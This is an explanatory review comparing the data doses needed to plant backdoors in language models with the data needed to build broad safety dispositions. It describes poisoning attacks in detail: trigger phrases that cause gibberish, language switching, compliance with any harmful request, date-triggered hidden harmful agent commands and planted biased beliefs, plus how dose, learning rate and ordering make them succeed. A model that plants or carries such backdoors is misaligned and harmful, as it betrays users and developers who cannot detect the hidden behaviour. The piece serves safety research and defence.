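# Backdoor poisoning doses and the amount of data needed for broad safety dispositions

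## What a backdoor and a safety disposition are, and how a dose is measured

A backdoor in a language model is a response that the model gives only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. An attacker can plant one by slipping text into the training data, which is called data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model trained for the study, the largest of which was more than twenty times the size of the smallest. A safety disposition is a much broader tendency, such as honesty or care with dangerous requests, that shows up across many situations, including ones absent from training. Developers also use data to build dispositions, and must decide how much to make. It is not obvious from the poisoning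 result that a few hundred well-chosen documents would be enough, partly because studies of backdoors and studies of dispositions measure different things and count their data differently.

### How developers train a language model

A language model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to assign a probability to each possible next token in a text. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable after that text. A document in the training set affects the model through many of these small adjustments.

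Pretraining is the first and longest stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pretrained their models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web text, plus academic papers and other sources, and published the data for every stage. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a base version of Llama 3.1 the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, a gambling law and calendar trivia. A model that has gone through the later stages gives only the name and the dates in office.

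Midtraining comes next, with the same next-token objective but a smaller, more selected set of text, often heavy on mathematics, code and instructions. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses a working definition of any phase between pretraining and post-training that has less data than the former and more than the latter. Olmo 3 had 100 billion tokens of midtraining, while the flagship model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, had about 1.9 trillion. One per cent of midtraining is therefore one billion tokens for Olmo 3 and about 19 billion for the K2-Horizon model.

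Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token prediction on example conversations. Preference training follows, using pairs of responses to the same prompt with one marked as better. In the original method, developers train a second model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning (RL) to raise the main model's scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the model directly on the pairs, without the RL step. Many developers then add RL on tasks with checkable answers. A program scores the model's attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

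A model learns different things from an example under these methods. SFT pushes it towards one particular response, token by token, whereas preference training, as Lambert points out, works on whole responses and also shows which kinds to avoid, so a thousand SFT conversations and a thousand preference pairs are not the same dose, even if both are about refusing the same requests.

### How researchers test for each

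*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. A user asks a small model for the capital of Peru and adds a wrong guess, Quito. The model answers Lima. When a certain meaningless phrase, the trigger, is put in front of the same question, the model agrees that the answer is Quito. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the attack works, here meaning that the model adopts the wrong guess. A working backdoor has an ASR near 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly, and the backdoor leaves it unchanged at about 0.88. A tester who does not know the phrase would have to guess it to activate the backdoor.

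Souly and colleagues add near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but different string on which the model behaves normally. It shows how precisely the model has tied the response to the trigger. Their main experiments used a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, and for this they measured perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. For a text of n tokens it is

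perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) ).

They generated text from 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

No single string triggers a disposition, so it has to be tested differently from a backdoor. The test must also separate what a model tends to do from what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate, and so may do badly at persuasion for reasons unrelated to skill. A useful test therefore offers a choice that the model could make either way. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues wrote 4,174 such questions with the help of another model. Each describes a situation facing an AI system, such as designing its own successor, and offers two actions. The bad action would be useful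 to almost any system with its own aims, because it brings resources or avoids a shutdown. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the bad action, averaged over eight prompt layouts. For 1,503 of the questions, they made no matching training documents, to test whether an effect extended beyond the scenarios in the data. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that picking between two written options is very different from acting in a real task.

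Models appear to have dispositions that are partly stable across prompts, though in one test the prompt affected behaviour more than the model did. *EigenBench* (2025) reports a test of five models, each under five personas set by an opening instruction, such as "utilitarian" or "corporate". The persona explained 79% of the variation in the scores and the underlying model 21%. These five personas differ a good deal from one another, and the split would change with other personas.

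Refusal, or declining a request, is the most familiar safety behaviour and needs two tests. One measures how often the model declines harmful requests. The other measures how often it declines harmless ones, called over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first test perfectly. Papers on refusal also report an attack success rate, but the attack in these papers is usually a user's attempt to talk the model out of refusing, and developers want the rate to be low.

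### Documents, tokens and shares

Researchers give the dose of a behaviour, meaning the amount of data that teaches it, as a number of documents, as a number of tokens or as a share of the training set. The units come apart as soon as the training set changes size. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens
- in the 12 billion tokens of a 600-million-parameter model, that is 0.0035%
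- in the 260 billion tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model, it is 0.00016%

The count stays fixed while the share falls by a factor of more than twenty. Earlier poisoning work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%. At the same document length, that would be about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger. An attack that needs a fixed share therefore gets harder as models grow, but one that needs a fixed count does not.

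The corpora in this calculation follow a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models to find the best use of a fixed budget of computation. Computation is roughly 6 × N × D for N parameters and D tokens, so on a given budget a larger model gets less text. One of their three methods fitted the model's prediction error, L, to the formula

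L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here E is the error that remains because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited data. By all three methods, parameters and tokens should increase in about equal proportion as the budget grows. The estimated optimum was 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 205 billion for one with 10 billion. People often call this ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter "Chinchilla-optimal", after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

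The rule is approximate, and few developers now keep to it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the best ratio at 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for its own data. Most developers who depart from the rule use more data instead, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Recent production models are trained on hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put recent models with downloadable weights at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The 7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* was trained on 22 trillion tokens, or about 3,000 per parameter.

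In a corpus of that size, 420,000 tokens would be about 0.000002%, and 250 documents might no longer be enough. The largest corpus in the poisoning study was some 85 times smaller, and in the from-scratch pretraining runs the ratio of tokens to parameters varied only from half to double what the rule gives. The evidence for a constant number of poisoned documents therefore comes mostly from experiments in which larger models were also trained on more data.

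Documents are also an imprecise unit, because they vary in length and developers often repeat some of them. In post-training, the usual unit is the example. Tice and colleagues, who borrowed most of their post-training from Olmo 3, used 2.15 million conversations for SFT, including 150,000 about safety, and 270,000 preference pairs for DPO, including 26,000 about safety. Safety examples made up 7% of the SFT data and about 10% of the DPO data. Both shares are far larger than the share of poisoned text in the data that Souly and colleagues used to pretrain models from scratch.

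### Two variables behind one word

The word "backdoor" conflates two properties that can vary separately. One is how rare the triggering context is in ordinary text. The other is how open-ended the response is, meaning how much it has to change from one input to the next.

| | Narrow response | Open-ended response |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare context** | Gibberish backdoor: a strange string sets off meaningless text | Triggered jailbreak: a strange string makes the model comply with any harmful request |
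| **Common context** | Ordinary refusal: the model declines harmful requests, however users word them | Honesty across all tasks: the model is truthful in code reviews, medical advice, reports on its own work |

The gibberish backdoor behind the figure of 250 is in the top left corner of the table. Honesty is diagonally opposite and differs from it in both respects, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters. The other two corners help because each changes only one respect. Souly and colleagues tested a triggered jailbreak by fine-tuning a model that already worked as an assistant, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. This is limited evidence about open-ended responses. Every harmful request needs its own answer, but the model may already have been able to write those answers, and perhaps it only had to learn when to stop refusing. The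 table shows how broad a response is, but not how much training has to add to produce it.

Triggers also vary in rarity, and some are everyday topics. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer to general questions unrelated to cooking. When the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea, it sometimes did, and the misbehaviour went well beyond recipes. For example, 8.7% of its answers to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A second experiment mixed insecure computer code with ordinary helpful chat. With 20% insecure code, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when the model was told to answer in the form of code. Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code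 made up 90% of the mix. A narrow cue can evidently trigger a broad disposition, so a test without the cue may miss it.

### The question

Tice and colleagues added text about well-behaved AI to pretraining and midtraining. Citing the poisoning result, they leave open "whether fixed data quantities suffice for influencing alignment priors". An alignment prior is their term for the mix of good and bad conduct that a base model shows when told to act as a particular character, such as an AI assistant. Souly and colleagues leave open a similar question, whether the data requirement grows with the complexity of the behaviour. Both questions bear on whether a small, fixed amount of safety data could shape the general conduct of a model of any size.

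One study planted a backdoor with about 420,000 tokens of poisoned text, while the other used about 5.5 billion tokens of text about aligned AI, roughly 13,000 times as much. The ratio depends on the unit. It is closer to 30,000 in documents, because the second study used about 7.5 million texts that were shorter on average. As a share of the corpus, it is about 3,300 when the comparison uses the poisoned model closest in size to the second study's model.

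None of these ratios measures how much harder a disposition is to teach than a backdoor, because only the backdoor amount is close to a measured threshold. In that experiment 100 documents failed and 250 worked, so the backdoor required between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. The 5.5 billion tokens used for the disposition were only an amount that was tried, set at about 1% of each training stage. Tice and colleagues got similar results with roughly a tenth as much when they added the text late in training, which lowers the token ratio to about 1,200. The experiments did not establish the amount below which the effect disappears.

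According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and alignment mostly selects a style, so a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align it. Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but thinks the hypothesis is the wrong lesson to draw from this, because such gains do not always carry over to harder abilities.

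Applying the poisoning count to dispositions would require showing that several differences do not matter. A backdoor's trigger rarely appears in ordinary text, so little in the corpus counteracts the poisoned documents. A disposition such as honesty has to compete with plenty of text in which people and fictional machines lie or help with harmful things. Honesty also has to appear in situations that no training document described, and it has to survive later training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the evidence on whether dispositions survive is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that Tice and colleagues tried neither the largest models nor the reasoning-focused post-training that such models now go through.

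## How few documents a triggered response needs

The example of an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024). Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, so the attacker controlled 100 million tokens. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. When the team reduced the attacker's share tenfold at a time, the lowest share at which the backdoor clearly worked was 0.001%, or 1 million tokens.

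Every model in that study trained on the same amount of text, so a fixed share of poisoned documents was also a fixed number of them, and the results could not show whether the share or the number mattered. A later replication, *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025), had the same limitation. It planted the same gibberish backdoor, along with one that makes a model repeat its private prompt. It used 235 million poisoned tokens out of 210 billion, again about 0.1%.

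In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) planted a backdoor in models that match images with captions, making them misclassify any picture with a small patch on it. With 300 poisoned images, the attack worked about equally well as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million images. With only 75, it stayed effective up to a million images but weakened at two and three million, so extra clean data could still matter when the dose was small. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the association, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million did every time.

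### Seventy-two pretraining runs

Souly and colleagues designed their study to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. The larger models therefore also got more clean text, which might dilute the poison and offset larger models' tendency to learn more from each example. So the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. This gave eight combinations of model and corpus size, with corpora ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination at all three doses, with three random seeds per dose, for a total of 72 models.

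They chose gibberish as the response mainly because they could measure it in a base model at any point during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors only show up reliably after fine-tuning. They counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity by 50. The typical probability of each token is one divided by the perplexity, so this could mean a fall from 4% (a perplexity of 25) to 1.3% (a perplexity of 75). They set the threshold by eye, where the text had noticeably degraded, but moving it would hardly change the result. By the end of training, perplexity had risen by more than 200 in every model that got 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and it never climbed in the models that got 100.

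All sizes learned the backdoor from 250 documents, but not equally strongly. In charts published by Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, the final rise with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished closer together, between about 355 and 460. The finding that a constant number of documents is enough therefore holds better for whether a model learns the backdoor than for how strongly it does.

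Measurements taken throughout training narrow the threshold further. With 250 documents in the corpus, the 2-billion-parameter model began to respond to the trigger about 45% of the way through training, after about 110 of them. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models followed at 55 to 60%, or about 140 to 150 documents, and the smallest model at 75%, or nearly 190. With 500 documents in the corpus, perplexity rose sharply after about a quarter of training, which is again around 125 documents. The runs with 100 documents seem to have had slightly too few to produce a response.

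On this reading, 250 was just one of the doses tested, and the true threshold for the three larger models may be nearer 110 to 150 documents, or 185,000 to 250,000 tokens. This is an estimate from the curves, as the study had no run with 150 documents in total. It fits reasonably well with the older results of Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish backdoor clearly worked with 1 million tokens and whose next lower dose was 100,000. However, they measured after post-training and counted a response as gibberish if a separate model gave it a perplexity above 100, so their test was different.

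Doubling or halving the corpus at a fixed model size changed little. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents on all three corpora, and the 2-billion-parameter model after roughly 100 to 200. This is the study's most direct evidence against dilution, because only the amount of clean text changed, but it covers just a fourfold range. Over the full range, the larger models' better learning could still have offset some dilution, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge.

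### Switching from English to German

Gibberish is a crude response because the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a more controlled one, in which the trigger makes the model continue an English text in German. They would have preferred a jailbreak, but a base model already continues harmful texts, so a jailbreak backdoor would have no visible effect until after safety training. Here, the ASR is the share of texts with the trigger in which the model switches to German.

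The researchers resumed pretraining Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, from about its halfway point to avoid the cost of training from scratch. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with different shares had similar attack success rates after training on the same number of poisoned samples, even though the runs with a low share had trained on much more clean text by then.

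Poisoned samples were each less effective when many were packed into the same batch, the group of samples (here 1,024) that a training program processes before each adjustment to the model. The model learned the backdoor from fewer poisoned samples when they made up a tenth of a batch than when they made up a quarter or half. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the backdoor, so extra poisoned samples in the same batch would be partly wasted.

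In their most extreme runs, Souly and colleagues trained on batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, and the attack success rate was high after four batches. That is only four updates to the model, but about 4,000 samples, 16 times the 250 in the gibberish experiment. The response and the model also differed between the two experiments, so packing poisoned samples together may not account for all of the difference. Poisoned web pages would normally be scattered through a corpus, and the researchers do not expect packing to matter in a realistic attack. But a developer adding safety data can choose where to put it, so a document count could be misleading.

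The team also used the runs with fully poisoned batches to test whether a model becomes harder to poison after training on more clean text. They started from three Pythia checkpoints, trained on about 73 billion, 149 billion and 298 billion tokens, and used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, for all three. Each checkpoint reached a high ASR after four batches. With the original learning rates, which were higher at the earlier checkpoints, reaching a high ASR took roughly the same number of batches, but the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

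### Fine-tuning a model to comply with any harmful request

For the triggered jailbreak, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This experiment comes closer to a disposition because the response was general compliance, even though the trigger was a single phrase. They tested the model on harmful questions that were not in the training data and removed training questions that resembled them, so the model could not pass by repeating a memorised answer. The ASR in these experiments is the share of triggered harmful requests that the model answers.

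As in pretraining, the attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and barely changed with the amount of clean data as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The models still refused when the trigger was absent.

One of these models, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that did not. With a similar but wrong phrase, it behaved normally 93% of the time. Without the trigger, it also refused 39% of 100 harmless questions worded to look harmful, up from 6% for the original assistant. Most of the increase came from fine-tuning itself rather than the poison, since a model fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples refused 29%. A fine-tuning set of this size can evidently cause an unwanted shift in a general tendency as well as plant a backdoor.

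The experiment shows that a large amount of unrelated text does not dilute the backdoor, but it does not test what a large amount of contrary text would do. The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions with ordinary answers. The training set also contained harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal, but Souly and colleagues always kept the number of these equal to the number of poisoned examples. A run with 30 poisoned examples had 30 refusals, whether the full dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

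*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) also gives some support to the suspicion that the model only had to learn when to stop refusing. It found that a similar backdoor needed about 50 examples in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, largely regardless of dataset size from 1,000 to 10,000. The training data contained no harmful answers, so the content of the models' harmful answers must have come from abilities they already had. If the same is true of the Llama experiment, planting the backdoor was a smaller task than teaching a model to behave well in situations where it has no suitable behaviour to draw on.

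### A formula for the Llama results

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues fit a curve to the Llama results. With n for the size of the dataset and b for the number of poisoned examples, it is

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b).

As b grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the second factor approaches 1, so the ASR climbs towards 86%. To find the dose for an ASR of 80%, set the left side to 0.8 and rearrange:

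0.86^b = ln(0.86 / 0.8) / ln n = 0.0723 / ln n.

This gives

- for n = 1,000: 0.86^b = 0.0105, so b ≈ 30
- for n = 10,000: 0.86^b = 0.0079, so b ≈ 32
- for n = 100,000: 0.86^b = 0.0063, so b ≈ 34

With a hundred times more data, the number of poisoned examples needed rises by between three and four, while their share of the data falls from 3% to 0.034%. The increase is small because b in the formula depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which grows extremely slowly. The curve fitted to the Pythia runs does not include n.

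Souly and colleagues warn against reading too much into these formulas. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches combinations of basic operations for a simple expression that fits the data. Many functions look alike over the tested range, and adding or removing a few results, or allowing the program other operations, can produce a different equation.

Another flaw in the Llama formula is that it cannot go above 86%, yet the model with 100 poisoned examples reached 96%. The printed curve for GPT-3.5 fits worse where it matters most, since it puts the 80% point well below the doses needed in the actual runs. The Llama curve usefully summarizes the results between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, but it would be unwise to extend it to a pretraining corpus.

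### What moves the count

The learning rate affected the number of poisoned samples needed far more than the amount of clean data did. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples each time. With the dataset held at 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned samples needed to pass 80% from 20 to 90. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

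GPT-3.5-turbo needed more examples than Llama before it reliably complied with harmful requests. OpenAI does not publish how its service fine-tunes models, so Souly and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the learning rate, the training method or the size of the model.

The order of the training data also mattered. In the main Llama experiments, the poisoned examples were spread at random through the training set, which worked best. Putting them all at the beginning made the attack mostly ineffective, because training on the harmless data that followed weakened the backdoor. Putting them all at the end worked about as well as random mixing when there were 100 or more poisoned examples, but failed with small numbers. This result for poison at the end held only at a constant learning rate. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, as it does in many training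 runs, poison at the end had little effect because the updates to the model were so small by then.

One result conflicts with the general finding about clean data. A dose of 20 poisoned examples worked better at the beginning of fine-tuning than at the end, even though all the harmless data came after it. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suspect that fine-tuning on harmless data makes the backdoor harder to learn. In support of this, when the poisoned examples came at the end, the model needed fewer of them with 1,000 fine-tuning examples in total than with 10,000, so more clean data did raise the required dose. The Pythia checkpoints showed no similar effect, although they differed by more than 200 billion tokens of clean text.

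The finding that the count stays constant thus applies to a given model and training recipe, with the poison spread through the data. A different recipe could easily require several times as many examples, or several times fewer.

### Whether more complex behaviour needs more data

Souly and colleagues left this question open. Their example of a more complex behaviour was an agent, a model that acts through tools and commands, taking harmful actions in particular situations. In its account of the study, Anthropic describes the main backdoors as simple and low-stakes, and adds that in earlier work it was harder to plant vulnerable code or bypass safety training than to produce gibberish.

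In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a prompt-repeating backdoor worked at a dose of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, especially in the larger models. A jailbreak backdoor had no measurable effect on safety at that dose, although a gibberish backdoor had worked with a hundredth of it. This doesn't establish that complying with harmful requests takes over a hundred times more data than producing gibberish, because they measured both after post-training, which trained the models to refuse harmful requests but included nothing comparable against gibberish. They also suspected that their models were too weak to write a coherent answer to a harmful request. The trigger did change the models' output, which often became incoherent.

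Later work on agents points to larger doses. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to issue one extra, harmful command whenever the system date fell in a certain year. It varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 runs, and counted a backdoor as planted if its ASR was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, whatever the amount of clean data, and success became common from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data did not predict the outcome. Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with ASRs from 23% to 99.7%.

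In these runs, clean data helped to confine the harmful command to the trigger, though it did not stop the model from learning the command. Of the 36 successfully backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 issued the command on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones. Souly and colleagues did not explore this effect in their Llama runs, because they always included one refusal for every poisoned example.

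Set side by side, the doses do not rise with the breadth of the response.

| Experiment | Response to the trigger | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining from scratch | Gibberish | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 | German instead of English | 50 to 90 |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | An answer to any harmful request | About 30 to 34, from the fitted curve |
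| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B | One fixed extra command | At least 750, often about 1,000 |

The most open-ended response needed the fewest examples, and a single fixed command needed the most. This is weak evidence about complexity, because almost everything else differs between the rows. Pallakonda and colleagues used a year as the trigger, which is much less distinctive than a strange phrase, and they set a higher bar for success. They also trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that a broad response must need more data than a narrow one. What the model could do before training may matter more than how broad the response is. Llama could presumably already answer harmful questions, while Qwen3-4B had to learn to add a command that nobody had asked for.

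Behaviour of this kind may be even harder to plant through pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful command in a 4-billion-parameter model with 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment. After post-training, the model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure reflects both how well the model learned the behaviour and how much of it survived post-training. The command was also a fixed string, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether a model could learn equally lasting behaviour that has to adapt to each situation.

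## Why a rare trigger avoids competition with other text

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean text did little to stop models from learning a backdoor, even when there was a hundred times more of it. This is probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger. A model learns from a document what comes next in similar contexts, so text without the trigger doesn't train it to respond to the trigger differently. Ordinary text can compete with what a model learns about honesty and refusal, because it includes situations that call for them.

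### How a model learns the connection

For the backdoor that switches from English to German, a poisoned document contains an English passage, the trigger and then German text. If the model gives the first German word probability p, training raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is strong at first and fades as the model learns.

This push makes German slightly more likely after the trigger, but also after English text in general. The rest of the corpus soon corrects the general change, because it contains a huge number of English passages that continue in English. That text hardly affects the connection between the trigger and German, since the parts of the network that respond to the trigger are mostly inactive on it. Each further poisoned document strengthens this connection, until the trigger alone causes the switch. This picture is simplified, because most parameters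 serve many purposes. Clean text does disturb the connection a little, and further clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor.

Clean text can even help to create a backdoor by correcting the general change. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor alone could reliably plant one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They saw this with misaligned behaviour in language models and with an image classifier. Poisoned examples alone are ambiguous because the response might be tied to the trigger, the task or the format. The clean examples rule out the task and the format. This would also explain why most of the backdoored models that Pallakonda and colleagues trained on plenty of clean data rarely issued the harmful command without the trigger.

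Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a version of this argument for classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. One of their examples is a spam filter. An attacker adds a small watermark to spam emails, labels them "not spam" and slips them into the training set. Suppose that ordinary emails use only some of the features to which the filter could respond, and that the watermark changes only unused ones. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − δ once the number of watermarked emails is of the order of

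m = (VC + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Here ε is the failure rate the attacker accepts, and VC measures how flexible the filter is. The number of clean emails does not appear in the formula, so the watermarked emails can be an arbitrarily small share of the data. If the filter has many more features than ordinary emails use, even a random watermark is likely to work.

The proof assumes a classifier that fits its training data perfectly, which a language model does not do. It also guarantees only that m examples are enough. A more flexible filter has a higher VC dimension, which raises m, but larger language models did not need more poisoned documents in practice.

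A trigger that resembles ordinary inputs is less protected from competition with other text. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) derives limits on how well a backdoor can work. In its analysis, the share of poisoned data does matter, as do the trigger and the distribution of the clean data. The best trigger of a given size moves an input in the direction where clean data thins out fastest. If clean data does not vary in some direction, even a tiny change in that direction can work as a trigger.

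### A counting model

A simple calculation shows how much difference contrary text could make. It is an illustration and not a law fitted to experiments. Suppose that k documents teach a response in a certain context, and that the corpus has N documents. A fraction c of these are contrary, meaning that they contain the same kind of context but continue differently. The teaching documents' share of that context is

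s = k / (k + cN).

Next-token training pushes the model's probability for the taught response, p, towards this share. The average error in the context is −s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p). It is lowest where its slope, −s/p + (1 − s)/(1 − p), equals zero, which happens at p = s. To reach a target probability t, a developer therefore needs s = t, or

k = cN × t / (1 − t).

With a rare trigger, c is zero, and the number of teaching documents needed does not grow with N. If instead one document in 100,000 is contrary, a corpus of 500 million documents has 5,000 contrary ones. A target of 90% then takes nine times as many teaching documents, or 45,000. A corpus ten times larger takes 450,000. Both counts are 0.009% of the corpus, so when contrary text is present, the teaching documents needed are a fixed share of the corpus rather than a fixed number.

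| Contrary documents | Teaching documents for 90%, corpus of 500 million | Corpus of 5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | The minimum for learning the response at all | The same minimum |
| 1 in 10 million | 450 | 4,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45,000 | 450,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5 million | 45 million |

The amount of data needed also depends heavily on the target. With 5,000 contrary documents, a target of 50% takes 5,000 teaching documents, and a target of 99% takes 495,000. A developer who wants a model to be honest almost every time would need far more data than one who only wants to make it honest more often.

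With no contrary text, the formula gives a share of 100% after a single teaching document, but 100 documents were too few in the gibberish experiment. The formula leaves out how much training a response takes to learn. If the minimum were 250 documents, a 90% target would require more than that once the corpus contained 28 contrary documents, or about one in 18 million in a corpus of 500 million.

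Even when a rare trigger removes the competition, the minimum dose can be high because the response can still be hard to learn. Hu and colleagues used a rare string to trigger their harmful command, so there was little or no contrary text. After 50,000 poisoned documents and full post-training, the model issued the command on only 0.8% of prompts, with 32 attempts at each. A tenfold larger dose, 0.1% of the corpus, raised this to 20%.

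The fraction c is difficult to estimate for a disposition because it depends on which contexts the model treats as the same. A novel about a lying robot counts against honesty only if the model connects the robot with its own role as an assistant. Chat data may be partly protected from competing text, as a trigger is, because developers mark the start of each turn with special tokens that web pages do not normally contain. A model could then learn one way of behaving in chats and keep another elsewhere. Chat behaviour would then take less data to teach, but it might also be less likely to spread to other settings.

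### Where networks depart from counting

Larger models learn more from each document, which would lower the minimum number of documents needed to teach a behavior. But they presumably also learn more from each document that contradicts the behavior, so the balance between the two kinds need not change. Greater efficiency could therefore offset the growth of the corpus for a backdoor, but not for a disposition that other text steadily contradicts.

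A document's influence can also depend on when it appears in training and how often it is repeated. In one pretraining run, Bordt and Pawelczyk watermarked some of the training data with faint numerical noise, and the watermarks added late in training were easier to detect in the finished model. They also planted benchmark questions with their answers. Four repetitions raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19. Bordt and Pawelczyk attribute the smaller gains than in an earlier experiment with about as much training to forgetting. A few hundred contrary documents near the end of training might therefore outweigh a larger number near the beginning.

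Among strings planted to measure memorization, those made of rare tokens were memorized most strongly. Planting 16 copies of such a string instead of one only doubled the measured risk that it would leak. An unusual string apparently gets much of its effect from the first few copies, which may be another advantage of rare triggers.

### Influence without a trigger

The experiments that come closest to testing the counting model are attacks meant to change a language model's opinion wherever a topic comes up. Zhang and colleagues included one such attack, which they call belief manipulation. They chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California. For each pair they generated 50 questions, put 40 into poisoned chats that always favoured one side, and kept 10 for testing. In the factual comparisons, the favoured side was always wrong. The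 attack succeeded on a pair if the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the chosen side than to one favouring the alternative.

The dose was again 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens. After SFT and DPO, models of all five sizes favoured the chosen side more often than unpoisoned models did. The chats imitated the formats of five other assistants, none of them used in post-training, so the bias carried over from one chat format to another. Spread evenly over 100 pairs, the dose comes to about a million tokens per pair, more than twice the amount that planted the gibberish backdoor. As with the team's backdoors, we can't tell from this result whether the effect depends on the absolute amount of poison or its share of the corpus, and the team tried no smaller dose of this attack.

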